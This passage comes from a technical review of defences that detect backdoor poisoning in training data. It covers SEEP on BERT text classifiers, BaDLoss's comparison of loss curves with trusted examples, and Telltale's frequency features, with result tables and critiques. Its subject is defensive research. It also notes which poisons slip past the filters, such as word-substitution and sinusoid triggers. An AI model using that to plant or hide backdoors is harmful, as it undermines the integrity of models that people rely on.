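| AG News | 99.7% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| QNLI | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

The 50% on OLID is only 7 percentage points above the error rate of a clean model, which is already wrong on 43% of those inputs. Average accuracy on clean test data never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with the undefended models.

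SEEP did best against inserted words and sentences, detecting at least 99.8% of the poisoned examples on every dataset. It missed more of the word-substitution poison, 9.5% on SST-2 and 6.3% on OLID. On OLID, that attack still succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a clean model.

SEEP's false-positive rate was highest on AG News. For the inserted-sentence attack, it flagged 23% of the clean articles, about 22,000, along with nearly all of the roughly 12,000 poisoned ones, giving a precision of about 35%. He and colleagues suggest that the poisoned articles lay farther apart in the hidden layer, so the search crossed more clean data to reach them. Even so, the retrained model lost only about one point of accuracy, perhaps because many of the discarded articles were easy. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training on a third of WinoGrande chosen for high confidence produced a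 worse model than training on a random third.

The AG News results also show how much a small amount of leftover poison matters. DAN, a detector that compares hidden representations with those of trusted clean examples, removed as many articles as SEEP. It missed 1.9% of the word-substitution poison (about 230 articles), while SEEP missed 0.6% (about 75). After retraining, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with DAN and 20% with SEEP.

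### What the training statistics contribute

He and colleagues then tested each part of the method separately. In one comparison, they removed as many examples as the full method did, but chose them using training statistics alone. The table shows the attack success rate after retraining.

| Dataset and attack | Training statistics alone | SEEP |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, inserted sentence | 4.1% | 2.3% |
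| SST-2, word substitution | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| QNLI, inserted sentence | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| QNLI, word substitution | 48.8% | 15.6% |

When the trigger is a fixed sentence, the model learns it easily and becomes confident in nearly all the poisoned examples, so the map alone is almost enough to find them. With word substitution, the trigger varies from one example to the next. He et al. think the model therefore takes longer to connect it with the target label, which would leave many of the poisoned examples lower on the map. SEEP can still find these as long as a few poisoned examples reach the very top.

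The choice of score matters as well. When He and colleagues chose seeds by ordinary confidence, the search went badly wrong:

| Dataset and attack | Detection rate, ordinary confidence | False positive rate, ordinary confidence | Detection rate, inverse confidence | False positive rate, inverse confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, inserted sentence | 79.3% | 26.3% | 100% | 0.03% |
| SST-2, word substitution | 62.6% | 46.2% | 90.5% | 5.7% |
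| QNLI, inserted sentence | 89.5% | 19.8% | 100% | 0.3% |
| QNLI, word substitution | 100% | 87.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues write that ordinary confidence eliminates missed poison and only adds false positives. Their figures support this in only the last of the four tests, where the search caught all the poison because it flagged almost the whole dataset. They attribute this to a small number of clean seeds. In the other three tests, the filter discarded clean data and also missed a good deal of poison.

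The stopping rule also affects the result. After filtering, word substitution on SST-2 succeeded 51% of the time with a Gaussian mixture model, compared with 29% with the kernel estimate.

### Fewer poisoned examples, or none

When 1% of the examples are poisoned, the top 1% is all poison only if every poisoned example outranks every clean one. SEEP nevertheless remained fairly effective when He and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate of the word-substitution attack. The table again gives attack success rates.

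| Poisoning rate | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, SEEP | QNLI, no defence | QNLI, SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.9% | 26.3% | 95.1% | 29.6% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 21.3% | 98.2% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 17.6% | 98.8% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 97.7% | 29.4% | 99.2% | 15.6% |

A clean model gives the attacker's output 22.4% of the time on SST-2 and 13.4% on QNLI, so most of these results are close to the best a filter could achieve. The exception is QNLI at 1% poisoning, where the attack success rate is about twice the clean model's. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which unlearns the examples with the lowest loss, did better than SEEP on QNLI at poisoning rates of 5% and above, with attack success rates of at most 0.2%. It failed on QNLI at 1% and on SST-2 at every poisoning rate. He and colleagues report no detection or false positive rates for these tests, so it is unknown how much clean data SEEP discarded.

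SEEP has no step for deciding that a dataset is clean. It always flags at least the top 1% of examples, and if there is no poison, all of its seeds are clean. When He and colleagues ran it on the four unpoisoned datasets, the accuracy of the retrained models changed from 92.4% to 92.3% on SST-2, from 84.0% to 84.4% on OLID, from 94.6% to 94.4% on AG News and from 91.4% to 90.9% on QNLI. False alarms therefore have little effect on accuracy on these datasets, but a curator can't tell whether someone has attacked the data from the fact that SEEP flagged examples.

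### Poisons in other parts of the map

SEEP's tests cover triggers that a model learns well, in datasets with a lot of poison. The loss curves of other attacks suggest that their poison would lie elsewhere on the map. Examples with randomly flipped labels fall at the bottom left with other mislabelled examples, at least until the model memorises them. Dirty-label poison would start there too if its trigger were too weak or too rare for the model to learn early.

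Partial backdoors would probably fall on the right of the map. In the cover-image case from the section on learning speed, a model that recognises the trigger but not the source class can give the target label a probability of only about 0.41. If the probability stays there for half of the epochs and then rises to 0.99, the poisoned example has a confidence of 0.70 and a variability of 0.29, which places it among the ambiguous examples.

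Clean-label poisons can fall among the easy examples because their content already fits the label. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses another kind of map, which plots scores from two models, a weak one and one trained on the poisoned data. Poisoned images from classical attacks gathered in one corner, but those from clean-label attacks overlapped considerably with the clean images.

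An example's position on the map also depends on how long the model trains. Suppose the model gives a poisoned example's label a probability of 0.5 at the first check and 0.99 at all later ones. The variability is 0.23 over three epochs and 0.07 over fifty, so the example looks ambiguous in a short run and easy in a long one.

Some training methods reverse the positions of poisoned and clean examples on the map. DBD, an older defence that Zhao and Wressnegger compare with HARVEY, first has the network learn image features without labels. The network then groups a poisoned image with others of similar content, so its false label gives it a higher loss than clean images have. In such a run, dirty-label poison would move towards the bottom of the map, and SEEP's seeds would come from the clean data.

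### Entropy and early changes in confidence

Later work has looked for better coordinates than mean confidence. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) look for examples that are safe to keep instead of poisoned ones to remove. They rescale the entropy of the model's predictions to run from 0 to 1 in each epoch, average it over epochs, and train a new model on the examples with the highest values. This leaves out most of the easy examples, so the defender doesn't have to separate poisoned from clean ones in the crowded region at the top of the map.

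In a test on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger and 5% poisoning, selecting the 40% of images with the highest average entropy captured almost no poison. Selecting by the average of one minus the model's highest probability captured a lot, which agrees with He and colleagues' finding that a plain mean of probabilities is a poor way to combine epochs. Entropy also ignores the given label. If a model has not yet learned a dirty-label poison and confidently predicts the image's true class, the entropy is low and the image is not selected, even though it would be at the bottom of a dataset map.

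Entropy alone did not exclude all the poison from subtler attacks such as image warping. The full method therefore also trains the network in each epoch to be less certain about the images it is already uncertain about, which widens the gap in certainty between poisoned and clean images. In the same experiments, Zhao and Wressnegger found that this gap shrinks towards the end of training. This suggests a limit to inverse confidence, because those late epochs would dominate SEEP's score over a long run. Training BERT for three epochs largely avoids the problem.

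*BadWindtunnel* (Zhang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the model's highest probability for any class rises during one epoch of training. This probability rises more for poisoned text than for clean text. The result is compatible with SEEP's map, because a standard dataset map starts with the probability after the first epoch. If an example's probability jumps during that epoch and then stays the same, the map shows it only as an easy example.

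Their method first swaps neighbouring letters in some of the words, which makes ordinary content harder to learn but affects the triggers less. It then takes the 5% of examples with the largest rise and treats their most common label as the attacker's target. Within that class, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the rises and trains against the examples that probably belong to the poisoned group. On SST-2 with BERT and 20% poisoning, the syntactic attack then succeeded 7.2% of the time. The rate after SEEP was similar, at 10.0%, but it comes from a separate experiment with different training settings. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reuses the step that identifies the target label, then has a large language model reconstruct the trigger. Neither study tests SEEP.

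SEEP also assumes that poisoned examples lie close together in the hidden layer and apart from clean ones, and this too depends on the attack. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that compare the hidden representations of new inputs with those of clean text. On SST-2 with BERT, the paper's own detector caught every input with a rare-word trigger but missed 44% of those with a syntactic trigger, and DAN missed 82% of the syntactic ones. SEEP missed only 0.1% of the syntactic poison on the same dataset, but its task was easier because the model had trained on those examples, and it had poisoned seeds to compare them with. The separation also depends on the layer, and SEEP always uses the last. Hu and colleagues found that, with a rare-word trigger, poisoned and clean text were heavily mixed in BERT's first layer but formed separate clusters in the fifth.

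## Can known clean examples show which loss curves are abnormal?

Known clean examples can show which loss curves are abnormal, but an abnormal curve often belongs to a difficult clean example, not a poisoned one. A defender who compares every curve with those of trusted examples can remove most of the poison in many attacks, but also loses a lot of clean data.

Alex and colleagues built their defence, BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics), on this comparison and designed it for datasets that contain several attacks at once. The defender does not need to know whether the model learns the poison faster or slower than clean data.

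### The procedure

Like MAP-D, BaDLoss compares each loss curve with the curves of known examples, but all of its known examples are clean.

1. Include 250 trusted clean examples in the training set.
2. Train a network for 30% of the epochs planned for the final model. This means 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, the German traffic signs, and 75 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After each epoch, compute the loss of every example without updating the network.
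3. Leave out any epoch whose average training loss is more than twice the mean of the last three accepted epochs.
4. For each example outside the trusted set, find the 50 trusted curves nearest to its own by straight-line distance, and combine the 50 distances into a score.
5. Remove the 40% of examples with the highest scores.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Step 3 leaves out epochs in which the average loss jumps, as sometimes happens when a dataset contains several attacks. On CIFAR-10 it jumped in epochs 2 and 21. Without this step, a single such epoch could contribute more to the distances than all the others together. If the last three accepted epochs had average losses of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, for example, the step would leave out the next epoch if its average were above 0.90. Some noise remains, and Alex and colleagues suggest that larger batches or a different architecture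 could make the curves steadier during the detection run.

Step 4 uses 50 neighbours, a fifth of the trusted set, so an example gets a low score only if many trusted examples behave like it. If 4% of the clean data is difficult in a similar way, about ten of the 250 trusted examples will share this behaviour, and the other 40 neighbours will be easier examples with quite different curves. A difficult clean example will therefore still get a fairly high score.

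### A distance example over three epochs

Take three trusted examples with these losses over three epochs, and use the two nearest instead of the 50 nearest:

- A: 1.2, 0.6, 0.3
- B: 1.4, 0.8, 0.4
- C: 1.0, 0.5, 0.2

A strongly triggered example has losses of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0. Its distance from C is

$$\sqrt{(0.4-1.0)^2 + (0.1-0.5)^2 + (0.0-0.2)^2} = \sqrt{0.56} \approx 0.75 .$$

Its distance is 0.99 from A and 1.28 from B, so the two nearest curves are C and A, at an average distance of 0.87. The table gives the same calculation for three other examples.

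| Example | Loss curve | Distance to A, B, C | Mean of the nearest two | Sum of their logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | 1.3, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.37 | 0.16 | −3.71 |
| Poisoned, learned fast | 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.99, 1.28, 0.75 | 0.87 | −0.30 |
| Difficult clean | 1.9, 1.5, 0.9 | 1.29, 0.99, 1.52 | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| Poisoned, learned slowly | 2.3, 2.0, 1.2 | 1.99, 1.70, 2.22 | 1.85 | 1.22 |

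Both poisoned examples score well above the ordinary clean one, although one has lower losses than the trusted examples and the other has higher losses. The test is two-sided because squaring the differences removes their sign. It can also catch a poison whose loss starts above the clean losses and ends below them, because differences in both directions add to the distance. A filter that flagged the lowest losses would find the fast poison but rank the slow one as the safest of the four examples.

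However, the score is less sensitive to unusually low losses than to unusually high ones. Losses cannot fall below zero, so even an example with zero loss in every epoch would score only 1.26 here, while high losses can raise the score without limit. The difficult clean example outscores the fast poison, so a defender using this score to remove the fast poison has to remove the difficult clean example too.

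The last two columns are there because the paper describes the score in two ways. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of 50 nearest trusted curves, its equation is

$$\sum_{\mathbf{g} \in \mathcal{N}_i} \ln\bigl(\lVert \mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{g}\rVert + 10^{-8}\bigr),$$

but its pseudocode takes the plain average of the distances. The 2024 preprint by Alex and colleagues adds up the distances without a logarithm, which ranks examples in the same order as the average. The two versions agree on the four examples above, but they can differ. An example at distances of 0.1 and 1.9 has a higher average than one at 0.9 and 0.9, yet a lower sum of logarithms, because the logarithm gives great weight to one very close neighbour. Anyone who reimplements BaDLoss has to choose between them.

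### Several attacks in one dataset

Most tests of backdoor defences use one attack at a time, but a dataset collected from the web could contain poison from several independent attackers, and a single attacker could use several triggers in case some fail. Alex and colleagues put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 together, each on its own images. They chose each attack's target class at random, so two attacks could share a target.

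A single model can learn several attacks at once. On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, the undefended models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and the attacks succeeded between 73% and 89% of the time on average. But some attacks became much stronger or weaker when combined with others. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack's success rate rose from 1% alone to 93% in the combined dataset, while on CIFAR-10 it fell from 67% to 35%. On Imagenette, the frequency attack rose from 52% to 91%, and the patch attack fell from 72% to 50%.

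Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, installed ten backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger on 1% of CIFAR-10. Averaged over four architectures, the triggers succeeded 98.5% of the time when they shared a target class and 86% when the labels were random. When the triggers did not share a target, none of the five methods they tried for repairing a model after training brought the average success rate below 49%.

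Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) has particular trouble with several simultaneous attacks, because it isolates a small set of low-loss examples and one attack can fill that set. On CIFAR-10 the set holds 500 images, which is as many as the frequency attack alone had poisoned.

Isolating more examples does not solve the problem. The version of ABL that Alex and colleagues tested removes the 15% of examples with the lowest loss, which is enough to include all the poison. It cut the success rate of the frequency attack to 15% and of the clean-label attack Narcissus to 5%, but the patch attack still succeeded 94% of the time and two blended attacks more than 99%. Many clean images evidently had lower losses than the poison from these three attacks.

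Defences that look for one unusual class have a similar weakness. For each class, Neural Cleanse, an older method, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. It treats a class as the attack's target if its change is much smaller than the median. On traffic signs, it cut the patch attack's success rate from 90% to 0.4% when that attack was the only one present. With all the attacks present, it removed nothing, because the attacked classes had shifted the median.

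*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) weakens 18 directions in the network's internal activations while the model runs, leaving the training data and the model's weights unchanged. It weakens this many because the effect of several triggers spreads over several directions.

### How well BaDLoss works

The table shows results with all the attacks present, before and after BaDLoss. Alex and colleagues tuned the method on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings for the other datasets. They shortened training on the full ImageNet-1k, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

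| Dataset | Share poisoned | Average attack success, before | Average attack success, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 8% | 81.12% | 7.98% | 91.76% | 88.43% |
| GTSRB | about 10% | 89.24% | 10.29% | 97.09% | 94.75% |
| Imagenette | about 9% | 72.81% | 19.17% | 90.85% | 85.58% |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.28% | 88.57% | 15.61% | 57.99% | 54.49% |

The eight other defences in the comparison left average attack success rates of 63% on CIFAR-10, 75% on GTSRB and 42% on Imagenette. Only Causal Backdoor Defense came close to BaDLoss on CIFAR-10, at 15%, and it was slightly better than BaDLoss on GTSRB, at 9.7%. But its models were only 71% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 72% on GTSRB, which is too low to be of much use.

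The ImageNet result is encouraging because 250 trusted examples can cover at most a quarter of the 1,000 classes. For the remaining classes, the curves of trusted examples from other classes were evidently similar enough to serve as a reference. The success rates of the patch, frequency and blended-pattern attacks fell from above 90% to below 3%. The random-noise attack still succeeded 30% of the time, and the sinusoid attack, which adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images, succeeded 46% of the time.

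The sinusoid attack was also the main failure on CIFAR-10, where its success rate fell only from 45% to 34%. It is hard to tell how much of a backdoor remained, because Alex and colleagues doubled the strength of the stripes when they tested the models and did not include a model trained on clean data in their results. Such a model might also misclassify some heavily striped images. When the sinusoid attack was the only one in the dataset, it succeeded 19% of the time without a defence and 20% with BaDLoss.

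On Imagenette, the patch attack fell only from 50% to 36%, and the sinusoid attack from 57% to 53%. Imagenette has about 9,500 training images, and Alex and colleagues suspect that the loss curves vary more in such a small dataset. They conclude that BaDLoss may not suit tasks with little data.

Single attacks should be easier to defend against, and they were on CIFAR-10, where their average success rate after BaDLoss filtering was 4.0%. On GTSRB, however, the average was 32.7%, three times as high as when all the attacks were used together. The random-noise attack succeeded 67% of the time and the sinusoid attack 61%, slightly more than without a defence. Neural Cleanse did much better, with an average of 9.7%. Alex and colleagues describe BaDLoss as comparable to the other methods on single attacks and do not explain why it did so much worse on them in GTSRB.

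Results also vary with the architecture. Across several attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after filtering was 4.5% for ResNet-18 and 16.5% for the deeper ResNet-34. The higher average for ResNet-34 was mostly due to the random-noise attack, which succeeded 78% of the time.

### How much data to remove

The share of examples that BaDLoss removes matters more than any other setting. This table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 with all seven attacks.

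| Share removed | Accuracy | Average attack success | Single pixel | Frequency | Patch | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.59% | 82.15% | 50.80% | 100.00% | 93.90% | 100.00% |
| 10% | 91.33% | 82.24% | 39.27% | 99.96% | 93.60% | 99.70% |
| 20% | 90.95% | 60.24% | 2.58% | 2.36% | 86.39% | 95.79% |
| 30% | 89.88% | 33.25% | 0.79% | 1.70% | 41.32% | 80.11% |
| 40% | 88.43% | 11.35% | 0.92% | 1.52% | 1.71% | 7.81% |
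| 50% | 85.75% | 6.39% | 1.27% | 1.59% | 2.14% | 1.80% |
| 70% | 80.30% | 5.75% | 2.28% | 2.57% | 2.90% | 2.22% |

Removing the 10% of images with the most abnormal curves discards 5,000 images, more than the roughly 4,000 that are poisoned, yet the attacks remain as successful as before. Many of the removed images must therefore be clean. This fits the three-epoch example, in which a difficult clean image scored higher than a quickly learned poisoned one.

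The single-pixel attack, whose average loss stayed above the clean average throughout training, is among the first to fail as BaDLoss removes more images. The patch attack, whose average loss curve was close to the clean one, fails only when BaDLoss removes 40% of the training images. That is 20,000 images, so its precision is only about 20% even if it catches every poisoned one. On GTSRB, BaDLoss caught 95% of the poisoned images at the same setting, which implies that it also discarded about a third of the clean ones.

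Alex and colleagues chose to remove 40% of the data after seeing these attack success rates. A real defender does not know the triggers, so cannot measure how often they work. Alex and colleagues suggest that a defender decide how much accuracy to give up and remove as much data as that allows. Their GTSRB results are a fairer test of the 40% threshold because they had already set it when they got them. Removing 40% of the data left one attack, the frequency attack, with a 49% success rate, and removing half lowered it to 3%.

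The average attack success rate is 11.35% in this table but 7.98% in the main results, although both are for 40% removal. Both sets of figures probably come from the same trained model, because accuracy and the success rates of five of the seven attacks are identical to two decimal places. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random-noise attack, which has a success rate of 29.69% in this table and 6.16% in the main results. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. BaDLoss is far better than no defence on either figure, but the 7.98% may be a little too favourable.

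### Comparing it fairly with other filters

Alex and colleagues changed several of the other defences to filter the data and retrain from scratch, as BaDLoss does. They found ABL's unlearning step unstable, so their version removes low-loss examples instead. They also adapted Cognitive Distillation, which looks for images that a network can classify from a very small part of the picture, to filter and retrain. The results therefore measure how well these methods find poison, but not how well the original defences work, because retraining fails if a small amount of poison remains, while ABL's unlearning needs only a small sample of it.

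BaDLoss also had the advantage of removing 40% of the data. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in the network's last hidden layer, removed only 15% of CIFAR-10 and left an average attack success rate of 46%. BaDLoss left 82% when it removed 10% and 60% when it removed 20%, so it was weaker for the same amount of discarded data. On GTSRB, BaDLoss was clearly stronger. It left 48% after removing 10%, while Spectral Signatures left 81% and the modified ABL left 86% after removing 15% each. Alex and colleagues do not report how the other filters perform when they remove 40%.

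### Memory and computing time

BaDLoss stores one loss per example per epoch. For ImageNet-1k, 1.2 million images over 15 epochs give 18 million losses, which take up 72 MB at four bytes each. Over the same number of epochs, five billion images would need about 300 GB, far less than the images themselves. Comparing the ImageNet curves with 250 trusted ones requires about 4.5 billion squared differences, which is negligible compared with training.

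Most of the compute goes to the detection run, which Alex and colleagues estimate at 30% of a full training run. Their pseudocode computes the losses in an extra pass after each epoch. They estimate elsewhere that a pass without updates takes a third as much compute as a training epoch, so the extra passes would raise the figure to 40%. But the final model then trains on only 60% of the data, so the whole procedure takes about as long as training once on everything. Neural Cleanse needs the equivalent of about 200 training epochs on a ten-class dataset and 860 on the 43 classes of GTSRB.

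*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that almost none reported running time or memory use. Only about 20% included a test on ImageNet-1k.

### Better use of trusted examples

BaDLoss judges each example by how far it deviates from the trusted ones. Poisoned examples with the same trigger may also deviate in the same direction, while difficult clean examples deviate for many reasons. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to reduce false positives. It uses the network's internal features instead of loss curves and needs 30 trusted examples per class.

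SCR approximates each example's features as closely as it can with a weighted average of the features of trusted examples from the same class, then subtracts that average. It then looks for a direction that many of the remainders in a class share, and flags the examples that lie far along it. Across three datasets and up to twelve attacks, tested one at a time, SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in every test, with an average false positive rate below 2% on each dataset. It flagged nothing on clean datasets. When Yang and colleagues scored examples by the size of the remainder alone, the average detection rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100.

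However, SCR does not solve the problem of several attacks. Before it flags individual examples, it picks out classes whose shared deviation is much stronger than the median class's. Without this step, it wrongly flags between 47% and 63% of the clean examples. But if attackers target most of the classes, the median rises, which is what defeated Neural Cleanse. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

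A defender could also use known poisoned examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that a defence with only clean references has to treat every deviation as suspicious, and that an inspection careful enough to certify clean examples will probably find some poisoned ones too. SAGE compares each training image with a small set of known clean and poisoned examples. Against three targeted clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the data.

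All these methods depend on someone correctly verifying the trusted examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that kept their true labels. In the same study, five defences that use trusted sets failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. For BaDLoss, that would be one or two of the 250 examples. Their curves would be only a small part of any group of 50 neighbours, so BaDLoss may tolerate them better than those defences did, but Alex and colleagues did not test it with a poisoned trusted set.

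## Can loss curves be separated without any trusted data?

Gao and colleagues' method, Telltale, separated most poisoned loss curves from clean ones in their own tests, without any trusted examples. The full version found at least 94% of the poison in every test and usually flagged less than 1% of the clean data. Their explanation of why it works is less convincing than these results, and there is little independent evidence.

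### How Telltale works

Raw loss curves overlap too much to separate, so Telltale keeps only the late part of each curve and converts it into different features.

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, and record the loss of every example at every epoch.
2. Watch the loss on a validation set. When it changes by less than a small threshold over several epochs in a row, treat the network as converged. Continue training for a preset number of epochs, then discard all losses from before convergence.
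3. Convert each remaining curve into a short list of numbers, its code, with an LSTM encoder.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to the code, and use the amplitude and phase of each frequency as features.
5. Cluster the examples with DBSCAN and remove the ones it separates from the clean data.

Telltale uses losses from late in training. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, it kept epochs 93 to 120 of a 120-epoch run, which gives 28 losses per image. Its validation set can come from the suspect data because it is used only to tell when the loss has levelled off. Anti-Backdoor Learning and BaDLoss instead use the early part of training.

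An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. Telltale trains one LSTM to turn a loss curve into a code and another to rebuild the curve from that code. Training makes the rebuilt curve as close as possible to the original, so the code has to retain the curve's main features. Telltale then keeps only the first network, the encoder. The paper at one point calls this step training a classifier, but its appendix describes an autoencoder, which needs no labels.

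DBSCAN forms clusters from crowded regions. Gao and colleagues set it to count a point as crowded if at least four points, including itself, lie within a distance of 5. Crowded points within that distance of each other belong to the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and any remaining points are outliers. For the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 50, DBSCAN finds two clusters of four and treats 50 as an outlier. K-means with two clusters would have to put 50 in one of them. It would also split the data in two even if there were only one group, whereas DBSCAN can return a single cluster for a clean dataset.

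Gao and colleagues describe the poisoned examples both as a separate cluster and as outliers, and they give no explicit rule for which examples to remove. Keeping the largest cluster would be the natural choice.

### What a Fourier transform can add

Gao and colleagues argue that a loss curve resembles a signal recorded over time, and that such signals are easier to tell apart by their frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites $n$ numbers $z_0, \ldots, z_{n-1}$ as a sum of waves:

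$$Z_k = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} z_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/n}.$$

Each $Z_k$ is a complex number. Its size $|Z_k|$ is the amplitude of wave $k$, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the wave's peaks fall.

The transform alone cannot make two groups easier to separate by distance. For any two sequences $z$ and $z'$,

$$\sum_{k} |Z_k - Z'_k|^2 = n \sum_{t} (z_t - z'_t)^2 ,$$

so it multiplies every distance by $\sqrt{n}$. DBSCAN would find the same clusters as before if its radius grew by the same factor.

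Any gain from this step must therefore come from splitting $Z_k$ into amplitude and phase, which does change relative distances. The table shows these changes for three pairs of invented four-number sequences.

| Pair | Original distance | Distance between transforms | Distance between amplitudes | Distance between phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0 | 3.85 |
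| (0.01, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0, 0) | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0 | 3.85 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.01, 0, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0 |

The spike's timing doesn't affect the amplitudes, and its size doesn't affect the phases. In the second pair, a tiny difference produces a large difference in the phases. This could help after convergence, when most losses are close to zero and differ mainly in the pattern of their small fluctuations, but it could also magnify noise.

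Phases cause another problem if Telltale uses them as plain numbers. Software usually reports phases between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, so two nearly identical angles, 3.13 and −3.13, differ by 6.26, which alone exceeds DBSCAN's radius.

The frequencies are also hard to interpret, because Telltale transforms the encoder's code, not the loss curve, and the entries of a code are not in time order. An encoder that produced the same entries in a different order would do its task equally well, but the transform would give different frequencies. A high frequency therefore does not mean that an example's loss oscillates quickly from epoch to epoch. One could test whether the order matters by shuffling the entries in the same way for every example and rerunning the rest of the method.

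Gao and colleagues compared amplitude and phase using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Amplitude alone separated the poisoned data fairly well, phase alone separated it less well, and the two together worked best. They do not report detection rates for this comparison.

### Removing parts of the method

Gao and colleagues also tested the method without the encoder, without the transform, and without either, using a universal backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The first row shows the corresponding result for the full method with a patch trigger. The precision can be calculated from the other figures.

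| Version | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.90% | 0.17% | 86% |
| Without the encoder | 85.17% | 35.30% | 2.4% |
| Without the transform | 83.30% | 40.10% | 2.1% |
| Without either | 68.50% | 47.12% | 1.4% |

Flagging images at random would give a precision of 1%, so neither part is much use alone. The frequencies describe oscillations over epochs only in the second row, where the transform acts directly on the loss curves. That version wrongly flagged about 17,500 clean images, so oscillations cannot explain most of Telltale's success.

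It is unclear whether DBSCAN's radius stayed at 5 in these tests. Two raw curves of 28 losses are more than 5 apart only if their root-mean-square difference exceeds about 0.94 per epoch, which should be rare among images that the network has learned. A radius of 5 should join nearly all the raw curves into one cluster and flag few clean images, but this version flagged almost half. Gao and colleagues may have rescaled the curves or changed the radius, though the paper mentions neither. A badly chosen radius could explain some of the difference between the rows.

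The next table compares the full method on entire loss curves and on the late part alone.

| Attack | Detection rate, entire curve | False positive rate, entire curve | Detection rate, late part | False positive rate, late part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, universal backdoor | 90.21% | 2.13% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Patch, partial backdoor | 88.95% | 2.52% | 97.29% | 0.27% |
| Narcissus | 84.00% | 4.34% | 96.00% | 0.61% |

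For Narcissus, the clean-label attack with only 25 poisoned images, the number detected rises from 21 to 24. The drop in false positives is more convincing, from about 2,170 clean images to 305.

The features matter more than DBSCAN for finding poison. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with K-means, the detection rate on a poisoned dataset was still 97.12%. DBSCAN's main advantage is on clean datasets.

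### Results on image attacks

The table gives Telltale's results on CIFAR-10. The network was VGG-16 for the partial backdoor and ResNet-18 for the other attacks.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% | 86% |
| Blended image | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% | 88% |
| Image warping | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% | 96% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% | 81% |
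| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% | 7% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% | 76% |

The partial-backdoor result is impressive because Telltale wrongly flagged only about 150 images, even though the dataset also contained 1,000 correctly labelled cover images with the same trigger. If Gao and colleagues count the cover images as clean, Telltale left at least 850 of them unflagged, so it was not simply detecting the trigger.

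The poisoning rate had little effect on the detection and false positive rates. With a patch trigger and VGG-16, the detection rate rose from 98.30% when 0.5% of the images were poisoned to 99.45% when 5% were, and the false positive rate fell from 0.22% to 0.17%. Precision rose from about 69% to 97%, mainly because poisoned images made up more of the dataset.

Telltale missed 67 images poisoned by warping and 14 poisoned with the invisible pattern. The trained network did not give the attacker's label to about 60% of them, so Gao and colleagues argue that these images have no backdoor effect. But it did give that label to the other 27 warped images and 5 images with the invisible pattern. The network also misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged. Failing to learn an image's label therefore does not determine whether Telltale flags the image.

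Telltale also worked on larger image collections. On Tiny-ImageNet, it found 98.42% of the patch poison and 99.75% of the blended poison, with false positive rates of 0.07% and 0.12%. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, where Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network for 30 epochs, it found 98.65% of the poison from a partial backdoor, with a false positive rate of 0.75%.

### Audio, text and age estimation

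Loss curves exist for any task that a network learns by reducing a loss, including estimating a number such as a person's age. Forgetting events have no direct equivalent in such estimation tasks because they require right and wrong answers. Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on one estimation task and on four classification tasks with audio or text.

| Task | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Epochs trained | First epoch kept | Detection rate | False positive rate |
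|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | Cough | 3% | 150 | 104 | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | Random noise | 1% | 50 | 27 | 94.65% | 0.27% |
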